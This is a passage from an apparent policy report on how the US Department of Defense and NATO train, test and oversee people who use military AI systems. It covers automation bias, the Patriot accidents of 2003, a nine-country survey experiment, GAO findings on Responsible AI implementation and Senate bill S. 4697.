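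More documents don't necessarily help. According to the Software Engineering Institute's slides on the "traceable" principle, "additional transparency can create additional complexity". An auditor may need the recogniser's whole file, with every image source and version, but a commander with an hour to plan needs perhaps one page listing the tested conditions, the error rates in each, the known failures and the version number. The testers have this information, but neither the Toolkit nor the September instruction requires them to put it on a page for the commander.

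## Training people and testing what they understand

A page listing a recogniser's tested conditions and error rates helps only a commander who knows how to use it. Paragraph G of the Declaration relies on training to produce that knowledge, and the Directive requires training for weapons. The US Department of Defense has published a plan to teach its workforce about AI and has told its testers to examine how well people work with AI systems. There is much less evidence on whether any of this makes people better at rejecting a machine's mistakes.

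### What the education strategy covers

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress required a strategy for educating service members about AI, including its possible biases and weaknesses. The Department of Defense completed its *DoD AI Education Strategy* in September 2020. The strategy also covers reservists and civilian employees in every career field, and it divides all these people into six groups by what they do with AI.

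| Group | Who belongs to it | What they should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Senior executives and general officers | Set a vision for AI and recognise possible uses |
| Drive AI | Managers who buy or develop AI tools | Choose and lead projects |
| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, testers and data scientists | Build, test and deploy systems |
| Embed AI | Technicians working alongside users | Fix problems in the field |
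| Facilitate AI | Product owners and interface designers | Build users' needs into the tools |
| Employ AI | Users, from infantry and pilots to medics and lawyers | Interpret outputs and use them in decisions |

Most of the workforce, including operators, belongs to the "Employ AI" group. The department wanted these people to know basic AI concepts, how to use their tools, "how to identify questionable outputs" and how to ask for new tools. Automation bias undermines people's ability to spot questionable outputs, but that skill appears only in the description of the group. The learning outcomes are interpreting outputs, understanding AI concepts and showing proficiency with an application. A good instructor would teach people to question outputs as part of interpreting them, but a course could arguably meet these outcomes without showing anyone a wrong output.

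The learning outcomes for senior leaders are to decide how to apply AI ethically, explain their vision for it and recognise where it could be useful. None of these outcomes covers where AI fails, although the wider curriculum includes its weaknesses and biases. Leaders trained mainly to spot promising uses of AI are poorly prepared to turn down a proposed use.

The commander on the southern road, an infantry captain, fits neither "Lead AI" nor "Employ AI" well. The department estimated that "Lead AI" had fewer than 1,000 military members, and its example of a commander was the head of US Central Command. The captain would probably fall under "Employ AI" and learn to use AI tools, but has to decide whether to use the recogniser on that road at all. None of the six groups is specifically for people who authorise a system without running it, whom paragraph G later put alongside users.

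The Department of Defense gave priority to senior leaders and development teams because its main aim was to deliver AI faster. Its first pilot course, in October 2020, enrolled 84 acquisition and requirements professionals. Users were to be trained on a particular application when they received it, so that they would understand its strengths and limitations. This timing makes sense because a soldier would forget much of a course taken two years before the system arrived, and paragraph G calls for training on particular systems. But it also delays the course until the project is under the most pressure to field its product. The department's AI centre was to supply common modules, such as an "AI 101", while the military services and other components designed and delivered the users' courses.

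The strategy includes twelve measures of success. Five count enrolments and completions, and three count AI applications and graduates working with AI. The other four are participants' satisfaction, their organisations' satisfaction, the cost per person, and scores on assessments before and after the programme. Only the scores can show what participants learned. Comparing them is useful because it avoids crediting the course with what people already knew. However, the department set no pass mark and planned to report the results internally.

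Later documents have added little for people who operate AI systems other than weapons. Memorandum 11's new curriculum was due by early October 2026, and the software instruction of September 2026 requires AI training for development teams. No other department-wide rule on what users must learn about a particular AI system seems to have been published since 2020.

### Testing operators and systems together

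Testers have more specific instructions than instructors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers operational testing, which shows whether a system works in realistic use. It requires testers to collect data on how well users can predict and interpret an AI system's actions, including when the system leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. Testers must also examine whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and evaluate the instructions and resources users receive.

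Testers could show operators 50 pictures from a dusty road and ask them to predict whether the recogniser will be right about each one. If the recogniser fails on 20, operators who expected it to be right about nearly all 50 don't understand how it performs in dust. The testers could then run the recogniser normally and see how many of the 20 failures the operators catch. Some people may do well on the first test and badly on the second, because someone who knows that a system is unreliable in dust may still accept its answer on a busy night.

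The manual also tells testers to evaluate the five AI Ethical Principles. One of these, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding, so someone has to judge whether they do. The manual refers testers to the voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit for details and doesn't set a minimum score for users.

One item on the testers' list is "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". Confidence is only desirable when it is warranted. An operator who wrongly trusts the recogniser in snow would score well on a confidence questionnaire even though they would do the job badly. The other items on the list partly make up for this, if testers measure behaviour as well as asking for opinions.

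The provisions on human-machine integration refer to users, so testers could satisfy them without checking what the commander who authorises the system understands. If the operators tested had three weeks of preparation and later crews get an afternoon, the results provide little evidence of what the later crews understand.

The Department of Defense excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) from the manual until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore does not cover a language model that summarises intelligence reports, although the model's users may find errors harder to spot than operators looking at a picture of a lorry would. The Department of Defense (2025) called the testing of generative AI "still in its infancy" in guidance on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on a system.

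Some tests with people can happen at that earlier stage. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) called for developmental tests in which actual operators perform complete scenarios in a controlled environment. These tests should reveal a confusing display while it is still fairly easy to change.

### What testers can tell a trainee

Operators can learn a system's weaknesses only if testers can describe them. The Department of Defense explained in the 2025 guidance that this is harder for learned models than for most equipment. Testers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, and from human factors research that conversation over a radio link gets much worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds, so they know to look there. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur, and unacceptable results may be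 scattered among ordinary conditions instead of occurring at the extremes.

This limits what even a good course can teach. An instructor can tell operators that the recogniser does worse in snow, but if it also misses an occasional lorry in clear weather for no apparent reason, there is no simple rule to teach. The guidance says such problem areas are hard to describe concisely to operators and decision makers. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from the average and searching deliberately for inputs that cause failures. Operators could at least practise on the failures this search finds.

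Test figures can also mislead people who haven't learned to read them. The 2024 manual requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall. For the recogniser, recall is the share of military vehicles that it flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are right. In the invented southern road example, recall was 90 per cent and precision was 32 per cent. If testers had tried the same recogniser on 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, it would have raised 90 right alerts and 5 wrong ones, a precision of 95 per cent. Both precision figures are correct, but a commander who relied on the test figure would expect nearly every alert on the southern road to be right.

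The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resembles the real environment. Testers who did this for that road would find the problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned more generally that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations (CNAS, 2025). It advised programme offices to develop the measures with both testers and operators.

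Testing people still matters when systems become more autonomous. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove the human operator or greatly reduce the operator's role, yet it still lists human-machine teaming among the specific challenges of testing autonomy. When fewer people can catch errors during a mission, more depends on what the commander understood beforehand.

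### How 81 right answers can hide 15 accepted errors

Suppose a recogniser makes 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and an operator has to accept or reject each one. All the figures in this example are invented. The choice is yes or no, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. The first operator accepts 76 of the correct recommendations and rejects 5 of the wrong ones. Together, the operator and the machine are right 81 times, compared with 80 for the machine alone.

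The operator has let through 15 of the machine's 20 errors, or 75 per cent, even though the result looks like a small success for human oversight. The improvement is small because the operator caught five errors but also rejected four correct recommendations.

Other operators could reach the same total in very different ways.

| | Accepts everything | First operator | Second operator | Third operator |
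|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, of 80 | 80 | 76 | 79 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Share of the machine's errors let through | 100% | 75% | 90% | 45% |

If an accepted alert leads to a strike, the third operator is much the safest, because fewer civilian vehicles get hit. If it only sends a drone for a closer look, the second operator may be the most useful, because they miss hardly any military vehicles. Overall accuracy treats a strike on a farmer and a missed military lorry as equal errors, so all three operators get the same score. A unit that required 80 per cent accuracy would also pass someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the screen.

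The total number of right decisions can also fail to show skill. Someone who chose nine recommendations to reject by drawing lots would, on average, reject about seven correct ones and two wrong ones, and finish with only about 75 right decisions. The first operator also rejected nine but finished with 81, so this operator could tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, though not nearly well enough for a job in which errors kill people.

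A confidence survey would probably not detect the problem. The first operator agreed with the machine 91 times in 100 and, if nobody told them which of those decisions were wrong, could honestly report that the recogniser was reliable. Asking how sure they were of each decision would be more useful. If they were 90 per cent sure on average, both when accepting the 76 correct recommendations and when accepting the 15 wrong ones, they felt no less sure when the machine was wrong. Course completion is even less informative, because all four people in the table could hold the same certificate.

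Testers therefore need to measure both the share of correct recommendations that people accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject. Measuring the second precisely requires many wrong recommendations. If people reject 5 out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rejection rate is about 9 to 49 per cent. If they reject 25 out of 100, it narrows to about 17 to 35 per cent. A good recogniser may take weeks to make 100 mistakes, so testers will usually have to insert some. They shouldn't insert too many, because operators who see a mistake every few minutes may become more suspicious than they would be in service.

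### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Even a well-designed test of individual operators can miss their unit's habits. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and involved the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. One of the accidents involved a British Tornado aircraft. The Patriot's automated tracking had failed, and so had its "identification friend or foe" system, which should have distinguished friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles.

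Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and grew worse because of an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. They do not describe the crews' training, so their account can't show whether a better course would have saved the aircraft. It does suggest that a course alone might not have been enough, because a crew member who had learned to doubt the system would still have worked in an organisation that left it on automatic.

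An operational test should use the unit's real default settings, time limits and chain of command, because an operator may easily reject a wrong identification in a quiet room but accept it when the unit's procedures favour the automated setting and an apparent missile is seconds away. The 2024 manual leaves room for this, since it says that testing will vary with how the AI fits into operational workflows. The Patriot of 2003 was not a modern learned model, so the case is better evidence of people deferring to automation than of how AI fails.

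### An experiment on AI knowledge in nine countries

Steene and Jenks claimed that people who understand a system will be less prone to automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn tested the related idea that the bias depends on how much people know about AI in general. Horowitz was the Pentagon official who presented the revised Directive.

The survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the pictures hid some or all of the identifying features. They had seven or ten seconds to answer in each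 of these ten rounds.

After most answers, participants received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" and others as still undergoing both. The researchers actually decided at random whether the advice was right, using equal numbers of right and wrong conditions, so it was probably wrong about half the time. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

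Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a middling AI background were the most likely to switch their answer when the advice came from an AI. Their index of AI background combines quiz answers with how familiar people were with AI and whether they had programmed or used it. The predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 per cent to 29, then fell to 22. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

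The researchers measured the background that people already had and didn't teach anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how a one-hour AI briefing would affect them. People who read about AI in the news may also differ from others in ways that the study's controls didn't capture. Still, the result is a concern for anyone planning such a briefing, because a little knowledge might move people from wariness to over-reliance and make them worse at checking the machine.

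The evidence for the drop among the most knowledgeable is also weaker because it comes from relatively few people. Three quarters of the index values were below about 0.31, and the highest was 0.86. The quiz was too hard to separate experts from the rest, since only 25 of the 9,016 people in the final sample got both questions completely right.

### Switching is not the same as automation bias

The more serious limitation is that the study mostly counts how often people switched answers, whether or not the advice was right. A switch could be someone correcting a wrong answer after good advice, which is what a decision aid is for, or abandoning a right answer after bad advice, which looks like automation bias. A fall in switching from 25 to 16 per cent could therefore mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, or that they ignored more advice of every kind.

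An additional analysis by Horowitz and Kahn comes closer to the distinction by separating switches that corrected a mistake from those that created one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This is the study's best sign that knowledge helps people use advice selectively. However, people who start with more wrong answers have more mistakes to correct, so the share depends partly on how well people recognised aircraft. It also doesn't show what fraction of the wrong advice they rejected, which is the figure that matters most for the recogniser.

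The study also suggests that skill at the task affects how people respond to AI advice. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, against 18 per cent for people who got all five right. The survey's description of the algorithm made little difference to people who had done badly, but those with perfect scores switched about 20 per cent of the time when it was described as well tested and 16 per cent when it was not.

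If that pattern holds for soldiers, teaching operators to recognise vehicles without help could improve oversight as much as teaching them about AI. The education strategy organises its six groups around AI skills, and it would be easy to cut back on ordinary recognition training once a machine does most of the recognising. The experiment doesn't prove that practice was the cause, though, since people who scored well may have had better eyesight or tried harder.

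Telling people that a system has passed its tests also affects how they use it. Participants were more likely to switch when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained "under these conditions", mainly if they already had fairly high trust in AI. Such a statement helps only if it is true of the conditions the operator faces. A crew told that "this recogniser has been thoroughly tested" may trust it more in snow than if they had been told nothing, even if the tests did not include snow.

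### From the public to trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for studying the public. Relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn see no reason to expect them to do it differently from other adults. They also argue that even senior officials don't yet have the decades of experience with AI in foreign policy that would lead them to decide differently. Nine national samples also allow comparisons that a few dozen pilots from one country can't. Earlier experiments on automation bias, they note, often had small American samples and rarely covered military uses.

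The argument is reasonable for untrained recruits but much weaker for trained crews. Horowitz and Kahn see an advantage in surveying the public because its answers are free of any bias from the "prior training that experts might have". If training can change the answers, results from untrained people may not hold for trained crews. The survey participants had ten rounds with an imaginary adviser and nothing at stake, whereas a crew may work with one system for months, learn that it confuses two types of aircraft, and discuss its mistakes after every exercise.

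Real crews might rely on the machine more or less than the participants did. Horowitz and Kahn cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm despite evidence that it works, showing that people become more cautious as the stakes rise. By that account, a crew that could kill somebody would rely on the machine less than a survey participant. But Horowitz and Kahn also cite research finding that time pressure makes automation bias more likely, and an air-defence crew faces high stakes with very little time. The Patriot accidents are a warning that organisational habits can lead people to rely on the machine even when lives depend on the decision.

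Findings on self-confidence are also mixed. People who were better at the practice task relied less on the AI, which would be good if they were rejecting its errors. But Horowitz and Kahn also cite Chong and colleagues (2022), who found that people often blame themselves for a poor AI's mistakes and keep relying on it, and that high self-confidence can make people reject good advice. An instructor who only makes operators more confident could therefore lead them to rely on the AI too little.

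The experiment is a good reason to suspect that general AI awareness courses don't reliably reduce automation bias, but it isn't strong enough evidence to predict how a trained Patriot crew, or a soldier watching the southern road, would behave. Horowitz and Kahn recommend studying people directly involved in national security, and more kinds of military task. Those studies would be worth doing before an armed force relied on a course as its main safeguard.

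### Testing whether a course or an explanation helps

An armed force could run such a study by randomly assigning its own crews to either an existing course or a new one that includes practice on the recogniser's known failures. It would then give both groups the same recommendations, some of them wrong. Random assignment would deal with the main weakness of comparing people by the knowledge they already have.

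The results would need to include the acceptance figures for both correct and wrong recommendations. In the invented example, the first operator accepted 76 of 80 correct recommendations and rejected 5 of 20 wrong ones. Suppose that after a course the operator rejects 12 wrong recommendations but accepts only 66 correct ones. The operator and the system together are now right 78 times, down from 81, because the operator has become more suspicious of every recommendation. If the operator instead rejects 12 wrong recommendations and still accepts 75 correct ones, the total rises to 87, and the course has taught them to better tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The first result might still be worth having if wrong alerts lead to strikes, but the armed force should know which of the two results the course produced.

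Explanations need the same kind of test. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidance says that explainable-AI techniques can help users and testers understand what drives a model's behaviour, and treats this as support for traceability. That is plausible for a tester who has a day to examine false alarms on tractors, but less obvious for an operator who has ten seconds to assess an alert. A coloured outline around a tractor's trailer might show the operator that the recogniser has reacted to the wrong thing, or it might just make the alert look more convincing. If the operator understands the explanation but still accepts the false alert, the explanation has not made the tractor's driver any safer.

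Commanders need a separate test, because they decide whether to use a system and seldom see its individual outputs. An examiner could describe ten missions, four of them in conditions where the recogniser is untested or known to do badly. The examiner would count how many of those four the commander refuses, restricts or asks more about, and how many of the other six they go ahead with. Without the second count, a commander who refused everything would get full marks. At least one mission should involve a road like the southern one, because a commander can pass a course on AI without learning that most alerts are wrong where military traffic is sparse.

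## The US record of implementation

In the US Department of Defense, the job of writing such tests, paying for them and acting on the results belongs to "Responsible AI", the programme that is supposed to put the five AI Ethical Principles into practice. The department issued a detailed plan in 2022 and had finished a little over half of it by April 2026. Most of the public evidence about the programme concerns councils, posts and tasks, and very little concerns what operators and commanders know about their systems.

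### The six tenets of 2021

On 26 May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed the memorandum that reaffirmed the principles and set out six tenets for implementing them.

| Tenet | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Governance | Oversight and accountability, both across the department and in each component (a military service, agency or command) |
| Warfighter trust | Education and training, and a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback |
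| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools, policies and processes for managing risk throughout an acquisition |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI in all applicable requirements for AI systems |
| Ecosystem | Cooperation with other agencies, universities, industry and allies |
| Workforce | Recruiting, training and keeping people who know Responsible AI |

Warfighter trust is the tenet closest to the understanding requirement. User feedback may be its most valuable item, because the operator on the southern road will probably be the first to notice the false alarms on tractors.

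But the tenet also changes the goal from understanding, which is the aim of the "traceable" principle, to AI that is "trusted and trustworthy". A department can raise trust by promoting a system, without helping people understand it. The tenet doesn't specify what the training should teach, so a course that made crews more confident without mentioning snow would arguably satisfy it.

The memorandum also created a Responsible AI Working Council of colonels and civilians of similar rank, and required it to write an implementation plan. Special Operations Command was the only combatant command with a guaranteed seat. The others, which run most US operations, had to rely on the Joint Staff or ask to join.

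The final plan was due within 150 days, by late October 2021. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) is dated June 2022, about eight months after the deadline.

### The Pathway's 64 efforts

The Pathway divides the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigns each to an office or component. According to GAO, many of these efforts aim to produce tools, processes and resources for building the principles into each stage of a system's life. The Responsible AI Toolkit is one such tool. The efforts on warfighter trust and the workforce are most relevant to understanding, because those two tenets cover training users. The efforts on requirements also matter, because requirements influence what testers try.

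CDAO, the department's AI office, provides guidance under the Pathway, and the components carry it out with their own money and staff. This makes sense for a department that uses AI for both payroll and missile defence, but it also means that a service can say it is implementing the Pathway even if it gives its operators only minimal training.

By April 2026, almost four years after the date on the Pathway, 29 of the 64 efforts (45 per cent) were still incomplete, according to a Military Times report on GAO's review of 14 October. That figure is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first efforts completed was for components to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. A simple count gives appointing a lead the same weight as building a training programme for a whole service, so the department could complete ten more efforts without teaching operators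 anything about the systems they use.

### The council and the empty posts

The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division responsible for Responsible AI had been busy with guidance on generative AI and government-wide risk-management resources. Four components said that more collaboration would have helped with problems they faced in those months. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the review, gives the examples of Joint Staff officials, who had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway, and Air Force officials, who struggled to get information about other components' practices while building their own oversight system.

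The council has met again since August 2025 but has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets. GAO warned that it could lapse again. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that inconsistent interpretations of Responsible AI guidance were among the problems that would then go unresolved. Another lapse would be a serious problem for a standard as loose as "appropriate understanding", because the council is the obvious place for the services to agree on what it means.

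The division had three people in February 2026, although a 2023 memo had authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny. The shortage probably contributed to the missed meetings, since the division had to organise the council while it was busy writing the guidance. The components are responsible for examining the 378 use cases, but their officials told GAO that better access to Responsible AI expertise would help them.

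Training is harder because the department has not fully defined and identified its AI workforce. This makes it hard to say who its "relevant personnel" are and what each of them understands. GAO recommended in 2023 that CDAO set a timeline for this work, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 the department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025, and in October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the work.

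GAO made two new recommendations: a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to an NPR story published by KJZZ. CDAO officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured, so the department's agreement may change little for some time. Neither recommendation requires anyone to find out what operators or commanders understand.

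### What ten answers can show

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. The components were the five military services under the department, three agencies (for defence intelligence, geospatial intelligence and threat reduction), Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

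All ten components had taken at least one step on governance for the chosen system, and nine had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. Seven respondents said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Four said the requirements for their system weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes puts this more strongly, saying that in four cases no requirements matched the tenets.

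The ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are, and GAO cautioned against generalising from them. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. CDAO officials also thought there were probably more use cases than the 378 they had on record, so nobody knows exactly what population the ten should represent.

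The survey was small, but it shows that four years after the department adopted the tenets, at least four projects had requirements that their own officials did not consider aligned with them. These answers deserve more weight than the favourable ones, because officials have an obvious reason to report that a project follows policy and little reason to invent a failing.

Some of the admissions may be less serious than they sound. GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, and a team still designing a system may reasonably not know who will monitor it. But early decisions are hard to reverse, and if the contract doesn't fund monitoring, it may never happen. The software instruction of September 2026 now requires continuous monitoring of performance benchmarks, so a team that still doesn't know next year who will monitor its system will have less excuse.

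Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. The four are arguably the worse result for understanding, because a team that has found no risks has no limitations to teach, and a recogniser with no known weaknesses has probably not been tested hard enough. The press, however, treated the six as the worrying result.

The survey also predates Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, and it ran while the council was not meeting or had only just resumed. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the ten survey answers can't show how projects responded to the strategy.

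None of the press coverage of GAO's survey mentions a question about whether operators or commanders understood their systems. The reported results concern oversight, requirements, risks, monitoring and the sharing of good practice. The survey did touch on whether components had taken steps towards training people, because it covered the tenets and training is part of warfighter trust. The respondents would have been the wrong people to ask about users' understanding, since they were officials involved in building the systems, not the people who use them.

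Bot Mutiny describes two written responses that bear more directly on what people can understand about military AI. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If that is generally true, teams working on secret targeting systems lack the tools for recording what those systems can't do. The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. That is mainly a problem for testers, who need to know what the training data left out.

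### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's strategy calls for an "AI-first" force in all components and, as GAO summarises it, puts the department on a "wartime footing". It sets new timelines for developing AI and directs the department to measure what new AI capabilities contribute to the mission.

Such measures could help people understand AI systems if they also counted the systems' errors. A count of how many more targets a unit can process per hour would show that the recogniser is useful, but not that two in three of its alerts on the southern road are wrong. A commander under orders to raise the count would also have a reason not to ask about these errors.

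The strategy also keeps the name "Responsible AI" but adds two ideas that are not in the 2021 tenets. It says Responsible AI should use models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. These constraints are the terms AI companies set for customers' use of their models. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it.

There is a fair case for the first of these changes, because the armed forces answer to elected officials and the law of war, and it would be odd for a supplier's terms of service to decide which lawful missions they can carry out. But a restriction can also reflect a model's limits. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department partly because it insisted that its technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to a Bloomberg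 story published by NDTV. If the department removes a supplier's restriction, its own testers and commanders still have to find out whether the supplier is right about reliability and where the limit should be.

Hegseth argued for speed in a speech at SpaceX that same month. He complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument is serious, because an opponent who fields a better system first may kill people whom a slower, more careful programme would have protected. A council that couldn't meet for most of a year also fits his complaint about committees.

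But to judge that a recogniser's mistakes matter less than a six-month delay, an official has to know how often it makes them and in what conditions. Careful testing produces that knowledge, so the claim can't justify skipping the tests that would show whether it is true of a given system.

### Targeting doctrine and over-reliance

In April 2026 the US military revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures its forces use to decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and opponents' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

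This change would make understanding more important. An operator who initiates an action usually has their own reason for it, such as a patrol report about a convoy. A person who monitors the system has to spot the wrong action among many right ones, perhaps within seconds, so they need to know beforehand what the system's mistakes look like.

The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". This wording is narrower than the Declaration's aim of reducing automation bias, because an operator who confirms every alert without checking it still counts as human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting makes the point better by saying that automation is no substitute for human thinking. It also holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

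The doctrine also called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but didn't supply any. The AI Ethical Principles already existed, but Bloomberg's account doesn't show whether the drafters thought them too ambiguous for targeting or didn't have them in mind.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said in a separate announcement that a planned network of AI agents would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. These statements are compatible with the doctrine, since they describe present practice and the new chapter describes the future. However, they do not address the "traceable" principle, which concerns whether the person who decides understands the system. A commander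 can make every decision while wrongly believing that 90 per cent of the alerts are right.

More AI might sometimes help that commander. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that connected systems could catch errors, for instance by comparing a proposed target with a public map and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have helped at the school in Minab, if outdated databases caused that strike. But people would have to understand the limits of this additional system too, because public maps can also be out of date.

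### Does responsible practice speed adoption?

Defenders of Responsible AI have largely accepted speed as the goal and argue that taking care helps achieve it. The department reasoned in the Pathway that trust and accuracy overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. In his view, people can exercise appropriate judgment over a system only if they understand its operating boundaries, which takes careful development, testing and training.

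Maven's hasty early contracts caused trouble, which gives this argument some support. Soldiers also tend to stop using unreliable equipment, so delivering a recogniser to a unit six months early saves no time if the unit then leaves it switched off for a year.

However, neither GAO nor Hegseth measures how much time responsible practice takes or saves, so both rely on plausible reasoning and selected cases. Some hesitancy is also correct. A commander who refuses to send the recogniser out in a snowstorm because they understand the system has slowed adoption. If the department values understanding only as a way to overcome reluctance, it will count that refusal as a failure.

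An office that has to promote AI may find it especially hard to welcome such refusals. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and by streamlining policy barriers. A good test can speed up adoption or prevent it, but only faster adoption would look like success for the division. A better argument for the understanding requirement is that it helps commanders use AI where it works and avoid it where it doesn't, even when that is slower.

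At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department is often not clear enough about who is responsible for what. In a letter of 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed "growing concern" that agencies had put the adoption of AI ahead of effective governance.

### Senate bill S. 4697

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would turn much of the policy on weapons into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it as S. 4697 on 8 June, three days after President Trump signed Memorandum 11. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. Much of its wording comes from the Directive, but several changes affect who has to understand a weapon and how well.

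| Subject | The Directive (2023) | S. 4697 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Department policy | Statute |
| AI Ethical Principles | The 2020 wording, which the department can change | The principles and the Pathway as they stood on 1 January 2025 |
| Explainability | Technologies and data sources explainable by relevant personnel | The same, "to the greatest extent possible", by relevant personnel with the necessary clearance |
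| Feedback to operators | The weapon's status | Also the quality and sufficiency of its input data |
| Review of training and doctrine | Periodic | Quarterly |
| Whose understanding the training serves | Operators and commanders | Operators and "designated commanders" |

The clause on input data would be the most useful to an operator. It would require a drone's display to show that the camera was delivering poor pictures in a snowstorm, which the Directive doesn't require. The clause might also cover old records, since data quality would surely suffer if a weapon took its targets from a database that nobody had updated for years.

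Each weapon would also have to keep records of target data, "decision logic" and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a review after an engagement. The "decision logic" requirement comes closer to covering the reasons for an output than anything in the Directive does. It is hard to say what record would meet this requirement for a learned model, since a reviewer could learn very little about those reasons from a log of scores and thresholds.

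The change from "commanders" to "designated commanders" could weaken the training requirement, perhaps by accident. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That makes sense for accountability, since it stops senior officers from blaming a captain or a machine. But read literally, it directs the training towards a general who may never see the area where a drone is used, rather than the captain who sends it there. Another clause partly repairs this by calling for training and procedures that make commanders and operators analyse a weapon's output instead of just accepting it.

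Tying the law to the principles as they stood in January 2025 would stop the department from lowering the standard by rewriting them. It would also give legal weight to the Pathway, even though it is unfinished. The bill would write the senior review of weapons into law, with some exceptions, so that the secretary couldn't abolish it with a new directive.

The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. The bill changes nothing for the department unless it becomes law, which requires both chambers to pass it and the president to sign it or Congress to override his veto. It lapses if that hasn't happened when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

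## How NATO and the endorsing states carry out their texts

Neither NATO nor the Declaration can make a national army train its personnel. NATO controls its own headquarters and agencies, but most of the soldiers who would use a recogniser in a NATO operation belong to national forces, which buy their own software and run their own courses. NATO's explainability clause allows for this by letting NATO and its members carry out verification, assessment and validation at alliance level, national level or both.

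### The Review Board and its certification standard

In 2022 NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into standards and tools that projects can use. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO's founding summary for the Board, NATO bodies are to comply with a certification standard for responsible AI once the Board has issued it. Member states can choose whether to use the Board's tools.

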